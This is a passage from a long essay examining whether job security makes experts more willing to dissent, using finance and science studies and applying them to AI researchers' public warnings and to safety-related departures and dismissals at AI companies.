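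This may be why people date Hinton's fears to 2023. In 2015, when he was 67, he told another researcher at a conference that politicians could use AI to terrorize people. Asked why he carried on with his research, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as Olson recalls from a *New Yorker* article of that year. He also told the magazine that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Few people took these remarks as a warning from the father of the field, and he didn't present them as one. He did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

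Press attention can also prompt people to speak. Hinton made his March 2023 remark about extinction in reply to a CBS interviewer's question, and reporters asked prominent researchers such questions much more often after ChatGPT's release. A less famous researcher with the same opinion would not have been asked. This helps explain why Hinton spoke that month, but not why he gave the answer he did.

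Bengio could sign the pause letter without a reporter asking for his views. Newspapers would have printed a warning from him in 2019, when he already knew Russell's argument, but he didn't give one until 2023.

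## Whether security makes experts depart from the consensus

Studies of hundreds or thousands of experts might show whether security makes people bolder, which three famous cases can't. Economists have mainly studied finance, where recorded forecasts and investments make it easy to measure how far each person departs from the rest. Sociologists and historians have studied which scientists take up a new idea while most of their colleagues still reject it.

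### Fund managers and stock analysts

The most detailed test is *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999), which followed 453 people who were each running a mutual fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. It counted managers as dismissed if they stopped running their fund and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or reappeared in charge of less money. By this measure, between 15 and 16 per cent were dismissed in an average year, though some of them probably left by choice.

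A bad year raised the risk of dismissal more for younger managers. Doing ten points worse than the average manager raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 percentage points for managers aged 44, the average age, and by 14 points for those ten years younger. Holmström's model predicts this, because employers learn more from one bad year when they hardly know the person. But Chevalier and Ellison point out that older managers may have entrenched themselves and become harder to remove.

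Among managers with the same results, those with more unusual portfolios were more likely to be dismissed. The table gives this difference in the chance of dismissal, in percentage points, for a portfolio one standard deviation more unusual than average.

| | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual mix of industries, manager aged 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Unusual mix of industries, manager aged 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
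| Unusual level of risk, manager aged 35 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Unusual level of risk, manager aged 45 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the three largest figures are statistically significant, but the estimates suggest that a 35-year-old who held an unusual mix of industries was worse off even after beating the market. If the same is true of scientists, a young researcher may be unwise to dissent even if they turn out to be right.

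Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each fund departed from similar funds in its mix of industries, level of risk and exposure to market-wide swings. On all three measures, managers ten years younger than average stayed 11 or 12 per cent closer to the norm.

That difference is small, between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, but small differences in the average can matter a good deal at the extremes, where the three AI researchers were. If boldness followed a bell curve and only people at least two standard deviations above the average spoke out, about 2.3 per cent of the group would do so. If everybody then became bolder by a fifth of a standard deviation, 3.6 per cent would speak out, and with a shift three times as large, 8 per cent would. Security could therefore multiply the number of open dissenters while more than nine in ten secure people still said nothing unusual.

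Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, show the same pattern. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and over bold forecasts even when these were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts accordingly kept closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often. An earlier draft (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1999) similarly reported that older analysts tended to forecast a company's earnings before younger ones did.

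An analyst who waits to make a forecast can see what others have said before committing to a number. Warnings about AI risk came in a similar order. Thousands of AI researchers signed the pause letter after Bengio's and Russell's names were at the top of it, but few had said anything comparable in 2014.

Experience is an imperfect stand-in for security, because experienced analysts may also know more and so have better reasons to depart from the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts who were experienced, had been accurate in the past, worked for large brokerages and followed fewer industries. A good record, specialization and a large research department all give analysts grounds for confidence besides a safe job. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*,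 a recent theoretical study, includes both possibilities in one model, in which a high reputation makes people surer of their own information and also cushions them if things go badly.

One way to separate the effects of security and knowledge is to look at people whose security changes while their knowledge stays the same. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after they change employers, when they still know how to forecast but have to prove themselves to a new boss. The paper suggests that the unfamiliar workplace may be the cause, a similar explanation that doesn't require analysts to fear dismissal. Either way, years of experience don't seem to make a person permanently bold.

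### The economists who grew more radical

Owen Lamont's study of economic forecasters is the best-known evidence that established experts dissent more, but it's weaker than it first looks. Lamont used year-end predictions from *Business Week*, made between 1971 and 1992 by 118 economists and 15 computer models. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), forecasters moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus on economic growth with every ten years of experience, a noticeable amount when growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent. Lamont concludes in the abstract of the published version, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), that forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established.

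But most of the change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. Lamont thought the owners made startling forecasts to get publicity.

Founders are secure in that they can't be fired, but less secure than an economist at a large bank in that they must find clients every year. Their boldness could come from their security or from their need for clients, and Lamont favours the second explanation. It fits Russell, Bengio and Hinton poorly, because none of them was selling forecasts, though it might apply to someone whose institute depends on donations.

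Later studies mostly failed to find the effect of experience. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, applied Lamont's method to the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists between 1982 and 2002 and got the opposite result. After ten years on the panel, economists were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average forecast of interest rates than newcomers. Mitchell and Pearce call this effect small. They did confirm that owners stand out. Forecasters whose firms bore their names were 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than others, a difference at least three times as large as that associated with ten years' experience. They also cite Jordi Pons-Novell's 2003 study of unemployment forecasts, which found differences by industry but not by age.

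Mitchell and Pearce acknowledge that economists on the *Journal*'s panel who make extreme forecasts and get them badly wrong may drop out to avoid embarrassment. The veterans who stay would then look cautious because the reckless ones had left, even if no one had become more cautious.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) also contradicts Lamont's result, using the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey, and attributes the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work. One obvious difference is that the Philadelphia survey keeps its respondents anonymous, so economists who want attention can't get it there by making a radical forecast. If anonymity explains the conflict, Lamont's older forecasters were bold for show, and their private opinions may have been quite ordinary.

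### When senior people have more to lose

The pattern is reversed among managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients. These managers have much more freedom than those of mutual funds. Boyson (2010), in *Implicit incentives and reputational herding by hedge fund managers*, tracked managers over their careers and found that the experienced ones herded more. They had good reason to, because senior managers who left the herd were significantly more likely than junior ones to see their funds fail, and they attracted no more new money.

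Boyson found something similar in earlier work on risk. Purdue University's *Bold, young hedge fund managers post strong returns, but fail more often* (2003) reports that mutual fund managers typically take more risk as they age, while experienced hedge fund managers take less.

These findings contradict the idea that age or seniority makes people bold, but they support the economic reasoning behind it. In both industries, the group penalized more for standing out is the one that conforms: young managers in mutual funds and senior managers in hedge funds. People seem to respond to the penalty they face, and whether seniority raises or lowers that penalty depends on the job.

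The three AI researchers' eminence alone, then, doesn't establish that they could safely depart from the consensus. An eminent person may be like a veteran mutual fund manager, whose employers already know how able they are, or like a veteran hedge fund manager, who has a large and fragile business to protect. A tenured professor is closer to the mutual fund manager, while even a famous founder of an AI company who depends on investors' confidence is probably closer to the hedge fund manager.

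### Who takes up new ideas in science

The most relevant survey of scientists covers neural networks, the field that made Hinton and Bengio famous. Rappa and Debackere sent questionnaires to researchers in 35 countries in 1990 and received 720 replies, which they analysed in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (1991). Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1970s, when perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked on them, and became respectable in the 1980s. Rappa and Debackere called the quarter of respondents who had entered the field earliest "pioneers" and compared them with those who came later.

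Among the 377 university respondents the study compared, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had started on neural networks as students, usually doctoral students, compared with about 54 per cent of the later entrants. The student pioneers were 24 years old on average. If security encourages unorthodox work, most of the pioneers should have been professors.

Like these young pioneers, Hinton made his first large departure from the consensus of AI early in his career. He took up neural networks as a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the early 1970s, about fifty years before his warning. He had neither status nor security then, and his supervisor had lost faith in neural networks.

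Rappa and Debackere suggest that students might be free to take such risks because they have no reputation to protect, don't yet need to win grants, and are expected to make mistakes. Professors have more at stake, because tenure gives them intellectual freedom but cannot remove the stigma of doing research that colleagues think hopeless. Rappa and Debackere also say that many students let their supervisors choose their topics, which is a reason to expect students to take fewer of these risks.

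The comparison could mislead, because the survey reached only people still publishing on neural networks in the late 1980s. Pioneers who began after their studies were about ten years older when they started than the student pioneers, so more of them may have retired. About 29 of the 95 academic pioneers had started after graduating. To explain the whole gap, the survey would have to have missed another 27 or so of them, which would bring the share of students down to 54 per cent. Nearly half of the older pioneers would then have left the field while all of the younger ones stayed. That seems unlikely, though a smaller loss could explain part of the gap.

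The pioneers cared more than later entrants about the subject's intellectual appeal, and less about funding, recognition or the opinions of leading researchers. Student and graduate pioneers were very similar in this. Rappa and Debackere conclude that the taste for unfashionable research may form very early and last. If so, Hinton may have ignored prevailing opinion at 75 because he always had, and his security would explain little.

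Historians have tested a related idea, expressed by the physicist Max Planck, that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents die. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond looked at when 67 British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The scientists who held out longest were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in when scientists accepted evolution.

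The history of continental drift seems at first to support Planck. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, he was an unsalaried lecturer in his early thirties who specialised in meteorology and astronomy. Smithsonian magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience* (2012) recounts that geologists mocked him, and that for decades older ones warned newcomers that any interest in drift would ruin their careers. One of his opponents was Thomas Chamberlin, the most eminent geologist in America, who had made his name by attacking orthodoxy. By the 1920s Chamberlin was secure, and he used his standing to defend his own old theory of the earth's origin, in which continents stayed where they were.

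According to the magazine, opinion turned in the 1960s as older geologists died and younger ones found new proof. Peter Messeri examined that period more closely in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), and found that while the evidence was still in dispute, older earth scientists were among the earlier ones to accept that continents move. This is the best support from the history of science for the argument from security, since the young geologists whom their elders had warned off the idea had careers to lose, unlike the established ones.

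Much larger studies tend to show that younger scientists are more open to new ideas. Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) describes a study in which Mikko Packalen, Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues searched a database of biomedical papers for the first appearance of terms that later became common. Scientists were more likely to use such new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later. But papers were most innovative when the first author was near the start of a career and the last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory, was in the middle of one. A junior scientist may be more willing to try something new when a more established colleague shares the risk.

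The largest study found that as scientists get older, their papers become more novel and less disruptive. Haochuan Cui, James Evans and colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, and counted each one's career from the first paper. Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that a paper is novel if it joins fields that other papers have not connected. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the older work it builds on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. The works that scientists cite also get older, by about a month for every year of their careers.

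The averages don't fully justify Evans's conclusion that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Disruption depends on how other people cite a paper, so it partly measures what the rest of the field needs at the time. A celebrated researcher may also have to spend more time on administration and less on reading, which would make their references older even if they weren't hostile to new work.

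In 1994, American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70, so tenured academics could keep their posts indefinitely. Steimer reports that American science then aged faster. Greater job security for the oldest professors did not bring the disruptive work one might have hoped for.

### What academic tenure changes

Age, experience and security usually rise together, and most of these studies can't separate their effects. Tenure makes it easier to isolate the effect of security, because a professor receives it on a particular date, with almost no change in age or experience.

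In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2025), Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues traced more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines before and after they received tenure. Their output rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards, it held up in laboratory subjects such as biology and fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. After tenure, they also produced more novel, riskier papers, but fewer highly cited ones.

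This is good evidence that job security makes scientists more adventurous in their research. The timing helps to rule out age as the cause, because researchers at the same career stage who got tenure in different years each changed direction around the time they got it. Russell's case also fits reasonably well, since he had had a secure job for years when he began to redirect his research towards controlling AI, a problem that might have seemed disqualifying in an application for tenure.

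Choosing an unusual research topic draws little attention, however, and tenure seems to do much less to help professors voice controversial views. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 professors about ten controversial conclusions in their field. Nearly all worried about social penalties for saying what they believed. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences as untenured ones.

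Tenured professors who fear being fired are probably overestimating the danger. But tenure doesn't protect against most of the penalties they worried about, such as the contempt of colleagues and hostile comments on social media. This is evidence for middle-status conformity and against the argument from job security.

Many people find the controversial conclusions in the psychologists' survey morally offensive, so a professor who endorsed them risked looking wicked, whereas someone who said in 2014 that AI might kill everybody risked looking silly. A long and distinguished record probably protects a person better against looking silly, since it is evidence of good judgement but not of good character. Tenured AI researchers may therefore have felt freer to speak than tenured psychologists, though nobody has put the same questions to both groups.

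### Forecasts, theories and warnings

The finance studies tend to find that older experts depart from the consensus more, and the science studies that younger ones do, largely because they measure different acts. An economist can change a forecast of next year's growth from 2 per cent to 4 just by typing a different number. This risks only the economist's reputation, and security reduces that risk.

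A scientist who adopts a new theory has to learn it, and may have to give up much of the knowledge that made them an authority. One of Wegener's critics complained that if he was right, geologists must forget everything they had learned in the last 70 years and start again. A geologist of 60 had much more to forget than a student did, and fewer years to benefit from starting again. A short career horizon therefore makes a damaged reputation less harmful, but it also makes new knowledge less valuable.

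Like a forecast, a public warning takes little work. Hinton did not have to master a new field before he told CBS that extinction was not inconceivable. But a warning can also conflict with the speaker's attachment to past work, as Bengio found, and in that respect it is more like adopting a new theory. Economic forecasters have no such attachment to last year's forecast, and Russell had less than Hinton or Bengio because he had built his career on other methods.

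People who signed the pause letter also risked angering colleagues in industry. Forecasters don't run that risk when they make a bold prediction about inflation, and none of the finance studies measures it. The studies probably also understate the pressure on AI researchers to conform, because someone who warns about AI, unlike a bold analyst, has no chance of being proved right before the next round of dismissals.

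Of these studies, the survey of psychologists covers the behavior most like warning, and it gives the least support to the argument from job security.

### James Hansen and the case against waiting

In climate science, the prominent researcher James Hansen warned the public 25 years before he left his job. On 23 June 1988 he told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the earth's recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. He was 47 and directed a NASA institute in New York that studies the climate. Many of his colleagues agreed that warming was coming but thought he had claimed too much too soon.

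The NASA climate scientist James Hansen had reason to expect trouble for speaking out. By his account, the Department of Energy withdrew research money after he published an alarming paper in 1981, and he had to lay off staff. In 1989 White House officials altered his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told the senators so. In 2006 he complained publicly that NASA's press office was trying to control what he said. He kept speaking out, and police arrested him at several protests while he still worked for the government.

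Hansen retired in April 2013, aged 72. He gave a reason similar to Hinton's. He wanted to take part in lawsuits against the government, which he couldn't easily do while working for it. Retirement let him do more, but he had already been publicly warning about climate change for 25 years.

Hansen's position was fairly secure in 1988. Civil servants have considerable protection against dismissal, and he had run his institute since 1981. His case is therefore consistent with the view that security helps, but it counts against the narrower idea that a scientist inside a large organization must wait until the end of a career to give a warning. He also had an advantage over Hinton. NASA didn't sell coal or oil, so Hansen could say that fossil fuels were dangerous without attacking his employer's product.

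### Whether a secure dissenter is more likely to be right

If security does free people to dissent, it frees those who are wrong as well as those who are right. The older forecasters in Lamont's study strayed further from the consensus and were less accurate. This is unsurprising in economic forecasting, where the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than any one of them, so a forecaster who moves away from the average will usually do worse.

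Mitchell and Pearce note, however, that the decline in accuracy with age disappeared once Lamont allowed for the behaviour of the self-employed. People who departed from the consensus to attract attention still made worse predictions, whatever their age.

Clement and Tse found the opposite for stock analysts, whose bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, because they made fuller use of what the analyst privately knew. The most likely reason dissent is worth more among analysts is that they can learn things about a company that their rivals don't know, whereas economists all work from much the same public statistics.

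AI in 2023 fell somewhere between the two. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and Bengio drew his conclusions from the same public programs as everyone else. Hinton had seen more from inside Google. Russell's argument about objectives contained no private information, so any colleague could check the reasoning. All three could interpret the evidence better than most people, which is a reason to listen to them but has nothing to do with how secure their positions were.

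Listeners might also want new information, not just accuracy. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts*, two researchers say that analysts who depart from company guidance may make less accurate forecasts, because companies can manage their reported earnings to meet the guidance. Yet they say these forecasts are more informative to investors, because they include something missing from the guidance. A warning about AI could be useful in the same way if it raised a possibility that the profession had neglected, even if the person giving the warning overestimated the odds.

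Security can increase the amount of dissent without improving its quality. Suppose 100 researchers each privately hold a different unorthodox opinion, and 10 of them are right. If only 10 of the 100 dare to speak, the public will hear on average 1 correct opinion and 9 mistaken ones. If all 100 become secure and 80 speak, it will hear on average 8 correct opinions and 72 mistaken ones. The seven additional correct opinions could be very valuable if one of them concerns a catastrophe, but the chance that any given dissenter is right is still one in ten.

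The example assumes that how strongly people hold a view doesn't affect whether they voice it. If people with more to lose need to be surer before they speak, a warning from a secure person is weaker evidence. In the earlier rough calculation, the value of a warning was 55 units multiplied by the speaker's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 20 years. A tenured professor who would lose 21 units by speaking does so once that estimate passes 38 per cent. A junior researcher whose blunder would fade with time would lose 42 units, and speaks only above 76 per cent. If both speak, someone who knows nothing else about them should conclude that the junior researcher is more convinced.

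There is some evidence for this from investment. Jiang and Verardo (2018) found in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?* that mutual funds that followed the crowd earned over 2 per cent a year less than funds that went against it, and attributed the gap to skill. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. A manager who goes against the crowd when it could easily lose them their job has probably seen something worth the risk.

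When Hinton spoke in May 2023, he had little to gain from Google's goodwill and little to lose from his colleagues' ridicule. This freedom is a reason to think he was saying what he believed, but not a reason to think he was right. Whether he was right depends on his arguments about digital learning and control, which a graduate student could have made equally well.

A secure researcher's silence is better evidence of what they believe than a junior researcher's silence. But if AI researchers are like the psychologists in Clark's survey, some of the tenured professors who kept quiet about AI risk in 2014 may also have been withholding their views.

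## What speaking cost people with less security

If researchers stay quiet because they fear for their careers, we would expect people who speak without much security to suffer for it. An employer might dismiss them or take back their shares, or colleagues might think them foolish. Economists' models of career concerns deal with damaged reputations, but nearly all the best-documented cases since 2020 involve actions by employers.

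### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a survey of known problems with large language models, including bias and energy use. Whittaker had Gebru and Mitchell in mind when she complained in 2023 that the public listened only once Hinton spoke.

The dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" shows how Google treated two employees who criticized a technology it was building into its products. The paper did not warn about catastrophic AI risk. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, had written in 2016 that she worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" among AI researchers, not about machines taking over the world.

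In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reconstructs the events, most of which the two sides agree on. In November 2020 a Google executive gave Gebru about a week to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was settled. She also emailed a list for women in her part of the company, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The executive replied that Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed.

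Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper wasn't good enough to publish, partly because it ignored newer work on saving energy. The conference's reviewers accepted it anyway.

Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her a month later, saying she had broken its security rules and removed confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

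It is hard to tell how much of this was punishment for the paper. Both women had been challenging Google's treatment of women and minorities for years, and one colleague told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was far outside the norm. Other Google researchers said they could usually settle managers' objections to a paper. But one employee said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the businesses Google cared about most. We would expect this if companies, like the Boston law firms' clients, punish disloyalty more than eccentricity.

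Gebru lost her job and her team, but her reputation did not suffer the way the economists' models predict, and many of her peers thought more of her than before. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition on her behalf, according to MIT Technology Review. She took part in workshops at the field's largest conference the week after she lost her job. By the following summer, she had received job offers and was raising money for her own research institute.

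Nicholas Carlini, another researcher at Google, complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems that a later paper reported. Brown reports in *Ex-Google researcher* that Gebru told a conference in 2021 that "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and that people who survive may not be touching anything the company finds important. If she is right, looking only at critics who still have their jobs will make the penalty for speaking out seem smaller than it is.

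### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement attached a financial penalty to criticizing the company. Like many technology companies, OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, a share in the company's value, which vested (became theirs) over time. The agreement said that in return for signing, a departing employee "will retain all equity Units" that had already vested, so OpenAI was offering people something they had already earned.

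Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that an agreement banned former OpenAI employees for life from criticizing the company, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. The blog Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her explanation that so little was known about a series of resignations because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking".

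Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He was 31 and had spent two years at OpenAI, where his work included forecasting AI progress. Unlike Gebru, he warned directly about catastrophic AI risk, and he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

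Daniel Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts it at about $2 million. Someone with another $20 million in savings would have only about 8 per cent of their wealth in a $1.7 million stake. This is one way money made Hinton more secure than Kokotajlo, apart from age or fame.

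OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested equity, whether or not they signed. A week after Vox's first report, the company promised to drop the ban on criticism, released most former employees from it and said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the wording sooner, as Quartz reported. On this account, Kokotajlo lost nothing by refusing. But an employee deciding whether to sign could not have known that. Someone who thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would take the equity would have faced an expected loss of $850,000, which could keep people quiet even if the company never carried out the threat.

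The two sides also disagree about whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, knew of the threat. Altman said he hadn't known and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over employees' equity (Business Insider). In a court filing a year later, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then joined its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Neither the documents nor Markov's statement shows that OpenAI ever carried out the threat.

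Kokotajlo's public standing rose after he left. Within five months, TIME had named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI. He founded a forecasting organization, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. Few people who resign can expect this, and he had no reason to count on it when he refused to sign.

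### Who signed the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The risks that worried them included the loss of human control and possible extinction. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protected them too little because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

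They asked companies to:

- give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body;
- let employees raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

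| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who gave his name, worked at Google DeepMind, while the group's public complaints were mostly about OpenAI. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, so leaving didn't remove every reason for caution.

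Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter by name. None of them worked for an AI company by then, so they could do so without risking a salary or shares. The anonymous signatories supported the same text on the same day, so the difference between the two groups is some of the clearest support for the view that security affects who speaks openly.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signatories for giving so few details of the recklessness they alleged. But confidentiality agreements still bound many of them, and may have limited both who spoke and what they said.

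The timing also suggests that the exit agreements had kept people quiet. The letter, which five former OpenAI employees signed by name, appeared twelve days after OpenAI released former staff from the ban, and their opinions of AI are unlikely to have changed much in that time. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, had also resigned that May, and their departures encouraged others to speak.

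Sutskever and Leike did not sign the letter, although Leike had publicly accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. They were the most prominent people who had recently left the company, so prominence alone did not determine who signed.

### Dismissals and resignations since 2024

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have since faced several accusations of firing people for raising concerns. The accounts in the table come mainly from The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, CNN (2026) and Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

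| Who | The employee's account | The employer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | He had sent the board a memo about weak security, and the supposed leak contained nothing secret | He leaked confidential information |
| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | He had repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and biases of Grok, its chatbot | No comment when he sued in June 2026 |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | She had opposed a mode that would allow pornographic content, and the accusation against her is false | She discriminated against a male employee, and the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised |
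| Three OpenAI workers, 2026 | OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety | They mishandled sensitive information |

Kim's complaint has the most suggestive timing. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to senior managers about AI safety (Ferra.ru, *Инженера компании Маска уволили за предупреждение о риске ИИ*, 2026). He now runs an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

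OpenAI's stated reasons in the other cases all concern conduct, as Google's did when it fired Mitchell. A company that wanted to remove a critic would probably look for such a reason. But people who think their managers are ignoring a danger are also more likely than others to copy documents or share them outside the usual channels. Both sides' accounts could be partly true, and outsiders have little way to tell whether the conduct or the criticism mattered more.

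The cases also don't show how risky it is to speak up inside an AI company, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employees have raised safety concerns. Six dismissals would be alarming if ten employees had done so, but much less alarming if a thousand had.

They do suggest that high rank gives little protection. Beiermeister was one of OpenAI's top safety executives, and The Next Web lists several other senior safety staff who left, or whose teams the company disbanded, between 2024 and 2026. If people regard a warning as disloyal, seniority may not protect the person who gives it, as Phillips and colleagues found among law firms.

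Most people who are unhappy with their employer's approach to safety probably leave without speaking publicly. In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of human-level AI remained, and described people "individually giving up" (Fortune, 2024). He also thought there was a chilling effect on publishing research about such risks. A few people do speak publicly when they leave. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

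Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up equity that would have begun to vest two months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared competition would push it to.

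The sacrifice made Coxon more believable. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is a form of advertising, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation post had more than 115 million views, so by 2026 a researcher who wasn't eminent could also get attention by being an insider and having given something up.

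### What the law now protects

California has since adopted part of what the letter's signatories wanted. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give those employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

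The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who can deal with the problem, but not interviews with newspapers. It also covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who works on something else. Even with the act in force, someone in Hinton's position in March 2023 who wanted to tell television viewers that AI might wipe out humanity would have had to rely on his employer's tolerance or his own savings.

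### Ridicule by colleagues

There is much less evidence that colleagues ridiculed people for worrying about AI, partly because ridicule rarely leads to a lawsuit or contract that would document it. The clearest recollection is about work on fairness. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-founded a workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, told Simonite that other researchers "thought it was silly to work on this". Researchers who thought it silly to study whether software treats loan applicants fairly probably thought it even sillier to worry about extinction. But the stigma around fairness work did not last, and two years later Hardt's workshop filled a hall at New York University.

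Most of what we know about how speaking about catastrophic AI risk affected people with less security is indirect. The AAAI's panel had dismissed outsiders' warnings as alarmist, and a student who read its conclusions could guess how a hiring committee might react. But the discussion was cordial when Russell raised the subject in Beijing, and Shane Legg's doctoral thesis on the danger did not stop him from co-founding DeepMind.

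The economists' argument depends on the damage lasting. Legg's career suggests that it can fade, although he succeeded by starting a company, not by getting tenure. A student who raised the subject, failed to find a post and left the field, or who took a supervisor's advice and never mentioned it, would be much harder to find than a co-founder of DeepMind.

The survey of psychologists gives some reason to think that people fear ridicule even when they keep their jobs. But it measured how professors expected others to react, and they may have been wrong.

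### Soares's case that people overestimate the cost

Nate Soares thinks people who worry about AI are usually wrong about this. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. Shortly before the book came out in 2025, he argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should state their fears plainly.

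He argues that fear of ridicule can produce ridicule, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. Someone who expects to look foolish talks about extinction with visible embarrassment, or mentions a smaller danger instead. Listeners notice the embarrassment and conclude that the idea is disreputable, and the speaker takes their reaction as proof that caution was wise.

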